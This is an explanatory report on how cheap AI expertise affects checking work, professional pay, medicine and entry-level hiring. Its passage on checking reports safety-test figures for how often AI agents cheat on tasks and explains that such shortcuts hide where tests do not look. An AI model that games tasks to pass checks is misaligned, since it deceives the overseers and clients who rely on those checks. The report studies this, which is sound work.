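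The estimated figure for human researchers was 77 percent. When researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed only about 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed their differences in pairs and the organisers kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77 percent when the organisers kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. For this kind of work, then, a second expert's opinion is little better than a coin toss unless the experts spend time discussing their differences, so a reliable check is expensive whoever does it. The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points either way for each model, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

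Checking also gets harder when the work may be designed to pass the check. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. These are safety tests, and cheating may be rarer or more common in everyday work. Still, a difference that large matters far more to the office than a few pence per contract in token prices, because cheating is harder to find than honest error. An honest mistake is as likely to be in an obvious place as anywhere else, but a shortcut taken to pass a test will usually be in a part the test does not cover.

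### Can AI check AI?

A company that can't hire enough reviewers can use another AI model instead, as the company in He and colleagues' study did. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's economic model, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero as computing gets cheaper, so more tasks appear affordable to verify and the measured gap closes. They argue that this improvement is largely an illusion, because a checker that learned from the same material as the producer will accept the same mistakes.

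The contract for the sale of a business shows how much less extra checks help when the models share the same misunderstandings. The AI makes a serious mistake in 5 percent of contracts. Suppose a second model costs another £5 and misses one mistake in five. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, serious mistakes remain in 1 percent of contracts, and one more such check would cut this to 0.2 percent. But suppose half of the mistakes come from something all the models have misunderstood, such as a recent change in the law. No model catches these mistakes, which affect 2.5 percent of contracts. The second model also misses one in five of the other mistakes, so 3 percent of contracts still contain a serious mistake, and adding more models cannot bring the figure below 2.5 percent.

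An office that assumed the mistakes were unrelated would expect a total cost of £1,010 per contract without the eight-hour human check and £1,405 with it, so it would drop the check. The true cost would then be £3,010, twice that of the lawyer working alone. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this false confidence, and it is a real danger. However, they assume the size of the effect in their model, setting the penalty for shared mistakes well above one without estimating it. Their paper shows what would follow if models strongly shared mistakes, but gives no evidence of how strongly current models share them.

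AI checking looks better when compared with the human checks that firms actually carry out. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, and an AI reviewer that finds something may well be better than a person who says nothing. People trained in the same profession also share blind spots. A £5 check that catches only half of the serious mistakes in the sale contracts would still save £2,500 in expected losses, so almost nobody should refuse an AI check at that price. It is harder to decide whether the AI check should replace a person.

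A check is trustworthy when its causes of failure differ from those of the system that produced the work. A proof checker fully meets this condition because it follows fixed rules and learned nothing from the material that misled the model. Running a program or looking up a quoted case in the law reports comes close. A second model from another developer is a weaker safeguard, because developers train on much of the same text. An office can also measure the problem directly by having a lawyer review a random sample of the contracts that the AI checker has passed. If 3 percent of them contain serious mistakes, the office will learn that the two systems share mistakes, though showing this reliably would take a sample of hundreds of contracts.

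Catalini is less opposed to using AI for oversight than the paper's warnings suggest. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini recommends tools that condense agents' work into signals a person can audit, much as a cockpit does for a pilot. Such tools would let one lawyer check more contracts well. At the company whose output doubled, no such tool had yet raised the number of careful reviews per person.

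### Which work is cheapest to check

Nobody has measured the cost of checking different kinds of work on a single scale. The order below runs from the cheapest work to check to the most expensive. Evidence supports the positions of proofs, tests and research proposals. The other positions are judgements based on how long checking takes and how soon mistakes show.

| Kind of work | How people can check it | What the check can miss |
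|---|---|---|
| Proofs in a formal language | A proof checker goes through every step | Whether the proved statement is the one that matters |
| Code with good automatic tests | The tests run in minutes | Untested cases, code that is hard to maintain |
| Bookkeeping, data entry, legal citations | Software or a clerk compares the work with a record | Errors in the record itself |
| Contracts and other expert documents | An expert reads them, often for nearly as long as writing them would take | Mistakes that the expert would also make |
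| Research proposals | Several experts compare their judgements and argue | Good ideas that experts undervalue |
| Business strategy, early investments | People wait years for the outcome | Whether skill or luck produced it |

This ranking does not follow difficulty or pay. Proving a hard theorem takes more ability than planning a shop's next five years, yet a formal proof is much easier to check than a five-year plan. Most of the evidence on AI and checking comes from software, which is near the top of the ranking because its work is unusually easy to check. In the Farsight interview, Catalini notes that software has the fastest feedback and the most automatic tests, and expects other fields to follow as AI makes more of their work measurable.

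A law office can already move some of its work up the table. Its lawyers could write down each client's standing instructions, such as the longest notice period and the highest liability the client will accept, and have ordinary software compare every contract with them. They would then check the instructions once and read only the clauses the instructions do not cover. The question of whether the client should sign at all would stay near the bottom, because the answer may depend on how the other party behaves three years later.

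## How cheap expertise changes professional pay and demand

Expertise is scarce competence at something people will pay for, such as a lawyer's ability to judge whether a client should sign a contract. Driving a car is useful, but most adults can do it, so it doesn't earn much. Few people can recite the telephone directory, but that skill has no buyers.

Expertise is different from both education and status. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson find that occupations whose tasks need more expertise pay better, even after adjusting for schooling. Artisans such as handloom weavers spent decades mastering their trades and were highly respected, but factories quickly wiped out their workshops after 1815. The weavers still had their knowledge, but making cloth no longer required it. Cheap AI could make a lawyer's knowledge of contracts unnecessary in the same way.

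### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both seemed doomed 40 years ago, because computers could do so much of the work.

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Filing and basic arithmetic | Tracking stock and working out prices |
| Tasks that remained | Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving | Counting and stocking shelves |
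| People able to do the job | Fewer | More |
| Change in wages | +39% | −13% |
| Change in employment | −32% | +175% |

Computers automated the easy tasks in accounting clerks' jobs. The remaining work required more skill, so fewer people qualified for it and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, computers automated the hardest tasks, which left work that almost anyone could do, and newcomers pushed wages down.

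The same arithmetic applies to any bundle of tasks. Suppose a lawyer files documents, reviews contracts and advises clients, and these tasks score 1, 3 and 5 for the expertise they need, an average of 3. The average rises to 4 if software takes over the filing and falls to 2 if it takes over the advice.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They scored each task by how specialised the words in its description were, on the theory that expert work needs expert vocabulary. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, and employment tended to fall. The measure is clever but rough, since some trades use a lot of jargon for easy work. The inventory clerks are also an awkward example, because online shopping created a boom in warehouse jobs over the same period. But the boom alone would have raised the clerks' wages,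 and their wages fell, so easier entry probably did matter.

An occupation that loses tasks has less work to share out, which lowers both pay and employment. A lawyer whose software does the filing might therefore have fewer billable hours, even while charging more for each. Whether a task counts as expert also depends on who does it. Proofreading software can help a professor by taking over a chore but hurt an editorial assistant by replacing a skill.

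Autor and Thompson describe two long-run scenarios. In one, people go on developing new kinds of expertise that nobody can yet picture. About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The transition is difficult because the people who gain from new work are seldom those who lost the old work. In the other scenario, machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, and human labour stops being scarce. Some goods, such as beachfront houses, would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell to pay for them.

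The choice between them depends on whether AI would learn the new specialties as fast as people do. The record since 1940 is weaker evidence on this than it looks, because earlier machines could not learn a new job from examples. Chess is a less comforting precedent, since teams of a person and a computer beat either alone only briefly, until the person no longer improved the computer's play. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs much like today's, and less certain about 2040 and 2050.

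### Whether cheaper services mean more work

A profession's total hours depend on how much more of its service people buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. Halving the price multiplies the number of cases by 2 to the power *e*. If AI also halves the hours that each case takes, total hours change by a factor of

0.5 × 2^e

which is below 1 when the elasticity is below 1. But prices need not fall as far as hours do. The table gives total hours, compared with 1 before AI, when each case takes half the time.

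| Elasticity of demand | Price halves | Price falls by a quarter | Price stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Whatever the elasticity of demand, if the law office keeps its fees unchanged, it gains no new clients, the lawyers' hours fall by half, and the owners keep the saving. If it cuts fees by a quarter, total hours still fall unless the elasticity exceeds about 2.4. Price competition is therefore good for professionals' employment when demand is elastic, even though they usually dislike it. If the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues assume between tasks also applied to whole services, hours would fall by at least 29 percent.

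Demand is most likely to be elastic for services that many people now go without. Medicine is the clearest candidate. *DxDirector*, a paper on an AI system for diagnosis, describes patient demand as exceeding what physicians can diagnose, and Autor and Thompson note that rural areas struggle to attract specialists. Law probably also has much unmet demand in disputes too small to justify a lawyer's fee, which is the market for Garfield AI's £2 debt-collection service. One-to-one teaching is another likely case. Demand is least likely to be elastic for services that people buy because a rule requires them, such as audits, which a company needs once a year at any price.

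Demand can be price-inelastic even when there is a shortage, however. Where insurance or the state pays, patients barely notice the price, and the shortage leads to longer waits. If AI halved the time a diagnosis takes, the same doctors could see twice as many patients, and no doctor would lose hours until the queue had cleared.

High elasticity is also unlikely to last through a very large fall in price. If AI cut the hours and price per task to a hundredth of their current level, total hours would fall to a tenth at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise a hundredfold at an elasticity of 2. But couples won't order thousands of wills each, however little they cost. Unmet demand is therefore a good reason to expect professional employment to hold up while AI is a moderately cheap assistant, but a much weaker reason if AI becomes nearly free.

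### Geniuses on demand

Some of a profession's cases are routine and others are new, a difference the analysis so far has ignored. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models a manager who decides which questions go to which kind of worker. Routine workers, such as paralegals and junior doctors, extrapolate from known answers, while geniuses create new ones. A genius here is any specialist who can do this, including a physician who diagnoses a baffling patient.

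The questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the only known answer is at the middle. The further a question is from the middle, the less the known answer helps. Let *d* be that distance, and let *q* be the greatest distance at which an educated guess is still worth making. A routine worker's answer is worth

1 − d/q

and nothing beyond *q*, where the worker sensibly declines to guess. A genius always finds the right answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the answer is worth

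1 − ηd²

where η (eta) measures how costly new knowledge is. The table traces both curves for *q* = 0.3 and η = 1, along with an AI genius that needs twice the effort (η = 2).

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Gain from using the human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
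| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Scarce geniuses do the most good on questions at a distance of 0.3, the edge of routine competence, rather than on the hardest questions. On closer questions, a routine worker would have done reasonably well. On more distant ones, as at the edge, nobody else can help, but the genius spends more effort on each answer. In a hospital, this means that the specialist should first see the patients whose cases are just beyond the junior doctors' ability. The hardest cases come next, still well ahead of the routine ones. The result holds when η is at most 1/(2q²), about 5.6 here. Above that, the best questions for a genius are slightly inside the edge.

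Agrawal and colleagues then assume an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. In the short run, they assume that routine workers keep their questions. Human geniuses move to the hardest of the questions that geniuses were already handling, where their lead over AI is greatest, and AI takes the easier ones along with questions that had gone unanswered. In the long run, the manager reassigns all the questions. Human geniuses end up with those at the far ends of the line, and routine workers may get none.

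The paper's abstract links this last result to AI approaching the efficiency of human geniuses, but the condition in the model is much looser. AI replaces every routine worker if its η is at most 1/q², which is 11 in this example. AI could therefore need eleven times the effort of a human genius and still replace them all, because it is competing with routine workers, whose answers lose value quickly.

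The model doesn't include wages, but the table gives a hint about them. Before AI, one more human genius adds at most 0.91 of value per question. Once the alternative is an AI genius, the human adds at most 0.25, at the very end of the line. If experts earn what they add, those at the top of a profession could keep the most interesting work and still lose most of their premium. This holds only under the model's assumption that AI geniuses are always right and nobody has to check them. If their answers needed checking, human experts and perhaps some routine workers would keep more of the work.

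### Workers, solvers and the price of computing

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models the same professions differently, as hierarchies of people who differ in how much they know. A person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems they can solve alone. People who know less become workers, who try each problem first, and people who know more become solvers, who handle only the problems that workers can't solve. If a worker solves 60 percent of problems and each request for help takes half as long as attempting a problem, one solver can support five workers.

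In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI has a fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can attempt problems itself as well as give advice, whereas non-autonomous AI can only advise. Unlike the AI in *Genius on Demand*, this AI harms workers through lower pay and leaves everyone employed, because the main model has more problems than people and machines can attempt. The next table shows wages calculated from Ide and Talamàs's equations with the values in their examples, where knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a solved problem is worth 1.

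| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI that knows 0.425 | Autonomous AI that knows 0.85 | Advice-only AI that knows 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Autonomous AI benefits the most knowledgeable people most, because they can put a large team of machines to work and handle only the problems the machines can't solve. Weak autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable, because it competes with them for routine problems and draws the best solvers away. Strong autonomous AI helps them a little, because it also gives them cheap advice. Professionals whose knowledge matches the AI's lose in either case. For example, a professional with a knowledge level of 0.85 earned 1.00 before and now earns 0.85, the same as the machine.

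Advice-only AI reverses the pattern. Beginners gain a great deal because they get cheap expert help from a system that can't take their jobs, while the top experts lose because fewer people need them. Ide and Talamàs point out that a regulator who limits AI to advice would therefore reduce both inequality and output. They use the distinction between advice-only and autonomous AI to reconcile studies in which AI assistants help weaker workers most with evidence that job advertisements are shifting towards senior people.

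*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models AI that can give wrong answers with confidence instead of visibly failing, so people must validate its work. If AI automates workers' tasks, firms hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who can catch the mistakes. If it assists workers, or if firms use it at the expert level, new recruits need less knowledge. Demand for senior experts may also hold steady or rise at first, before better AI reduces it.

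Luis Garicano, whose earlier work founded this theory of hierarchies, responds to *Genius on Demand* in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). He argues that comparing the cost of a person with the cost of a machine is not enough, because pay depends on what is scarce once AI is everywhere. He describes three cases. If computing is scarce, people earn money by saving computing, for example by solving a problem so the AI doesn't have to. If computing is plentiful and AI is autonomous, problems are scarce. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and the money goes to whoever owns the problems, such as a firm with a long list of clients. If computing is plentiful but every job still needs a person, all the income goes to labour, and pay becomes more equal.

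In the second case, firms can still preserve employment by finding new work for AI. Suppose a solved problem is worth £100 and AI solves 80 percent of the problems it is given, so each attempt is worth £80 on average. Suppose also that it costs £30 to turn a vague need into a task AI can attempt, with the right data and a way to check the result. Firms will keep creating such tasks until computing is scarce again and its owners earn the remaining £50 per task, and people's time will keep some value. If preparing a task costs £80 or more, firms will not create new ones.

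The theory is a good answer to the claim that very capable AI must make workers redundant, but it shows only that their pay stays above zero, which could still be too little to live on.

### Medicine as a test

Diagnosis is one of the most expert tasks doctors do, and AI has become very good at a simulated version of it. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) announced a study that *Science* published on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, choose tests and argue.

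The test comes from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary. A separate model, the gatekeeper, holds the rest of the file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question or test request. The doctor or AI can commit to a diagnosis at any point. The researchers also add up what the visits and tests would have cost.

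| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Doctors with textbooks and online references | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on more typical emergency cases, while physicians scored 47 percent. A cheaper configuration scored 81 percent on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

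Doctors in the new study could use references, unlike those in the 2025 version. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that the 21 generalists in the earlier version scored 19.9 percent without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Allowing references closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI, so lack of access to books was not the main reason the doctors did badly.

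A better objection is that hospitals would normally pass such cases to specialists or a team, as the Chinese technology site IT Home noted, and the study included neither. The simulation also differs from a clinic because its gatekeeper has the complete case file, whereas real patients may forget symptoms or describe them misleadingly. *DxDirector* puts misdiagnosis in ordinary practice at close to 20 percent, yet the doctors in the study got 53 percent of the typical emergency cases wrong. The two figures measure different things, but the size of the gap suggests that the test understates how well doctors do with real patients. The study is strong evidence that AI can outperform a lone generalist at working through a case file, but it provides no evidence about patients' health.

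IT Home also reported that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, and that Microsoft's way of combining them added to it. This matters for pay because any hospital can rent a general model, so diagnostic skill of this kind would not stay scarce for long.

Autor and Thompson predict that if AI can diagnose patients, doctors' pay may fall as they lose their monopoly on diagnosis, while nurse practitioners could earn more by taking it on. Whether this happens depends on licensing and scope-of-practice rules, which set the tasks that people with each qualification may do. In the United States, these rules often keep nurse practitioners from making complex diagnoses, and Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to defend the restrictions.

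Suppose a half-hour appointment costs £50 with a doctor and £25 with a nurse practitioner, and AI makes the two equally accurate. If a country lets nurse practitioners diagnose, the price can halve, which lowers doctors' pay, and more patients in remote areas can get an appointment. If it doesn't, and AI halves the time a doctor needs per patient while the fee stays at £50, a doctor with a long waiting list can earn twice as much per hour.

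Licensing also changes the advice-only case in Ide and Talamàs's model. In that case, the least knowledgeable people gain most because anyone may use the AI to solve problems. If the law requires a licensed person to be involved each time, the income goes to people who already hold licences.

Liability is another reason to keep a person involved. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model called CheXNet beat radiologists on some tests of reading scans. Garicano observes that radiologists' pay and the demand for them have since reached record levels, and says this is because scans in real hospitals vary more than test images and because somebody has to be liable. A summary of a later Princeton talk adds that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and that these tasks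 are difficult to separate from reading the scan. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes a similar point about offices, where managers also allocate authority and settle conflicts.

Radiology shows that software can outperform experts at one task without soon making them redundant. It is weaker evidence about which of these reasons kept radiologists employed, and some of the reasons are likely to last longer than others. Liability, for example, can be transferred by agreement. If a software supplier or an insurer agreed to cover the cost of mistakes, as insurers already do for doctors, a hospital would need a person on each case only where the law or the work required one.

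Patients may also prefer a human doctor. The Princeton summary calls the extra that people will pay for a human a "humanness premium", and lists it with regulation as something that can protect a job after AI has mastered its tasks. Simulations cannot measure this premium. It is probably larger for receiving a cancer diagnosis than for renewing a prescription, and smaller for patients who would otherwise wait months to see a doctor. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. The study will test how well the system works with real patients, but it will not show how many would be content without a physician, because every patient will also see one.

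## Professional jobs so far and the training of beginners

Hospitals did not lay off their radiologists, but an employer can shrink its staff without layoffs by hiring fewer beginners as older workers leave. It can also keep everyone and change their tasks. Layoffs, reduced hiring and changed tasks show up in different data, and some of the disagreement about AI and jobs comes from looking at the wrong data.

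### Where each change shows

If the law office dismisses two lawyers, they appear in payroll records as departures and in the unemployment figures until they find work. If it decides not to hire two graduates, the only sign is that the office has fewer young lawyers than before, or than other offices have. The graduates may not be counted among unemployed lawyers, because American statistics sort unemployed people by their last job and a new graduate has none. If the lawyers all stay but spend their mornings checking contracts drafted by software, the payroll doesn't change. To detect that shift, researchers have to ask workers what they use AI for, as Bick and colleagues did, or study records of its use.

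Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, told a Stanford summit in 2026 that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others (Stanford, 2026). That is good evidence against mass layoffs, but we can learn little from it about graduates who never got a first job in those occupations.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), has the most detailed evidence on missing hires. It first appeared in August 2025 and now has data up to June 2026. The paper uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow the same firms month by month. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

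Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young employment in the exposed occupations about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two exposed groups at the start. The missing jobs are therefore at most about 1 percent of the total, a loss that a study pooling all ages could easily miss.

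The gap comes from hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as other young workers did, but their hiring rate fell further behind after 2022. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Hyman and colleagues, whose 2026 study suggests more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.)

The study compares young people in exposed occupations with young people in less exposed ones and with older people in the exposed occupations. The older group helps to test other explanations. If high interest rates or a slump in demand had hurt the exposed occupations, their experienced workers should have lost jobs too, yet the number aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. This test isn't conclusive, because firms in trouble often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners most.

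The researchers therefore also adjusted directly for other possible causes. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. The ranges are based on the paper's standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
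| Occupation's sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All of these | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. The earlier hiring boom is a poor explanation too. The pattern persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, and they have since fallen below it.

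Adjusting for education removes half of the gap, and the rest could be chance. Employers may now want fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations. The pattern is also weaker in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI.

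In an interview with EconoFact (2026), the economist Jed Kolko says that studies disagree partly because "exposed" can mean that AI will replace the worker or that it will help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated the two with records of how people use Claude. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in automation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Where people mostly used AI as an aid, employment was flat or rising. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern, which points towards AI. The researchers call their results descriptive and make no causal claim. The results give strong evidence that beginners in these occupations find it harder to get in, and moderate evidence that AI is a main reason.

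### A shortfall of 1.5 million jobs

A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US reached a larger number by a simpler method. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment and compared the result with actual employment. On that trend there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, not to layoffs.

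The report compares employment with its past path, not with a group of similar workers unaffected by AI, so it cannot rule out other causes that arrived after 2019. It lists higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible contributors. Reversing a hiring boom should only return employment to its old path, so ending up 1.5 million below it means that firms cut too far or that something else changed. Higher interest rates could push employment below the old path. That path may also have been about to flatten.

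The report's evidence on job advertisements bears more directly on AI because it compares industries. In those with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. The fall is modest, and the averaging period includes a hiring boom. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit, backed by two dozen companies and philanthropies, whose purpose is to help workers train for an AI economy.

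### Studies that find little effect

The best-known contrary result comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with workers in the same line of work whose employers did not. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

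The Danish study compares users and non-users in the same occupation. Interest rates and overhiring would affect both groups, so it controls for them better than the American studies do. But it mostly covers people who already had jobs, and they did well in the American data too. It also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much work on their own. The Danish and Stanford results are therefore easier to reconcile than their titles suggest.

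American studies of whole sectors and occupations disagree more directly. A research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that Johnston and Makridis, using data through 2024, linked AI exposure to employment gains in exposed sectors. Tucker found less hiring of early-career workers in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although some of the decline may have started earlier. ChatGPT could do little office work in its first months, so the speed of the decline is a reason to suspect another cause.

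*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect on employment. It did find a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, concentrated among low earners. Because the study pooled workers of all ages, it could have missed a fall in employment among beginners. Its pay result is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, in which employers hired fewer people but left base pay unchanged.

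### The apprenticeship argument

If employers have stopped hiring beginners, the professions may also end up with fewer experts. The argument is that beginners become experts by doing routine work, which AI now does. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, expresses this idea in the title of a column, *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (Harker, 2026).

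*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) turns the argument into an economic model. In the model, universities teach knowledge, such as legal doctrine, and firms develop judgement, which comes from thousands of supervised decisions. Before AI, firms needed juniors to do routine work, so juniors gained judgement at no extra cost and nobody had to decide whether to pay for it. AI changes only the price of routine work. Once a machine does that work more cheaply than a junior, the difference in cost becomes the price of training the junior.

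Suppose a trainee costs a law office £40,000 a year and software can do the same work for £4,000. Three years of training then cost the office £108,000 more than using the software. If a trained lawyer would later earn the office £200,000 more than the lawyer costs, training is worthwhile as long as the lawyer stays. But if there is an even chance that a rival hires the lawyer as soon as the training ends, the expected return falls to £100,000, and the office hires no trainee. A manager who looks only at this year's profit would refuse even if every trainee stayed. In theory the trainee could cover the extra cost by accepting £4,000 a year, but hardly anyone could live on that.

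Zhang's model rests on the plausible assumption that people learn by doing. The assumption is weakest for routine work, because routine tasks differ in how much they teach. Reviewing 500 leases teaches a trainee what a normal lease looks like, and so how to notice an odd one, but filing them teaches much less. If trainees learn mostly by watching a partner decide and hearing the reasons, a firm could drop the routine work and keep the learning, provided it still had a reason to employ them.

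The evidence that AI is taking this work is mixed. The payroll study suggests that it is, since employment of young workers fell where people use AI to automate. But most firms that use AI apply it to only a few tasks, which seems too little to explain a 19 percent gap by itself. Some employers may have cut graduate hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Those cuts would look the same in the payroll data, but would be easier to reverse.

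Whether the professions run short of experts depends on how long the fall in hiring lasts. If a career lasts 40 years, a stable profession replaces 2.5 percent of its members each year. If 19 percent fewer beginners entered every year, the profession would be about 5 percent smaller after ten years, and all the missing people would have less than ten years' experience. The shortage of senior people would come later and take as long to repair as it took to develop. No data can show it yet, because the graduates whom firms did not hire in 2023 would still be junior. By the time these people would have become senior, AI might do senior work as well, and output would not suffer much. If it cannot, firms that relied on it would lack experienced people to check their contracts.

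One proposed remedy is for beginners to practise with AI. A trainee could review a contract, compare the result with the software's review, and ask about each difference. Trainees could also work through old deals with known outcomes, and junior doctors could diagnose simulated patients like those in Microsoft's test. AI makes the cases and feedback very cheap, but the trainee still needs a salary, so the remedy works mainly by shortening the training. If practice cut the training from three years to one, the office's extra cost would fall from £108,000 to £36,000. That is well below the £100,000 it expects to get back, so it would hire the trainee.

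Zhang proposes that universities organise the practice through "micro-residencies", short programmes in which students do work of immediate value for a firm while they develop judgement. In the model, every firm gains by taking part whatever other firms do, even if its manager is short-sighted. This addresses firms' incentives, but the model cannot show how much students would learn. A student who made 20 supervised decisions a day for ten weeks would make 1,000 of the thousands that Zhang thinks are needed to develop judgement. Some kinds of judgement are also hard to teach by simulation, such as that of the senior partner in Zhang's example, who abandons a deal with clean accounts because of how the other company's managers behave.

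### Ten people and an AI

Economists have recently had this argument about their own profession. Jason Furman, now at Harvard, chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama. In October 2026, *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quoted him as saying that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and today's AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Nine days later, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) wrote that the CEA had about 35 staff when he ran it, and that he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did.

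Furman used AI to produce most of Econvitals, his website of economic data and commentary, and his system Paperwright turns a short prompt into an economics paper. In an interview with the Technology Policy Institute, *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch* (Furman, 2026), he describes giving it one sentence about Britain's minimum wage and receiving a 90-page paper three hours later. Irwin found Furman's AI papers remarkably competent, though not good enough to win a young economist tenure. Furman says that with fact-checking agents the work is more reliable than any human's. But he built the system and can recognise a bad paper, whereas many of the people who will use such systems cannot.

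Furman argues that a job's exposure to AI depends on its tasks rather than on the worker's ability. As a junior staffer at the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Clinton, he wrote short memos, tracked data and helped with speeches, and he thinks AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of that job. When he later chaired the council, he mostly briefed the president, testified to Congress and sat in meetings, which AI can't do. The National Economic Council hires similar young people to run meetings and build coalitions, and he expects most of them to be safer than some senior economists at the CEA. A measure of exposure based only on occupation would miss this difference.

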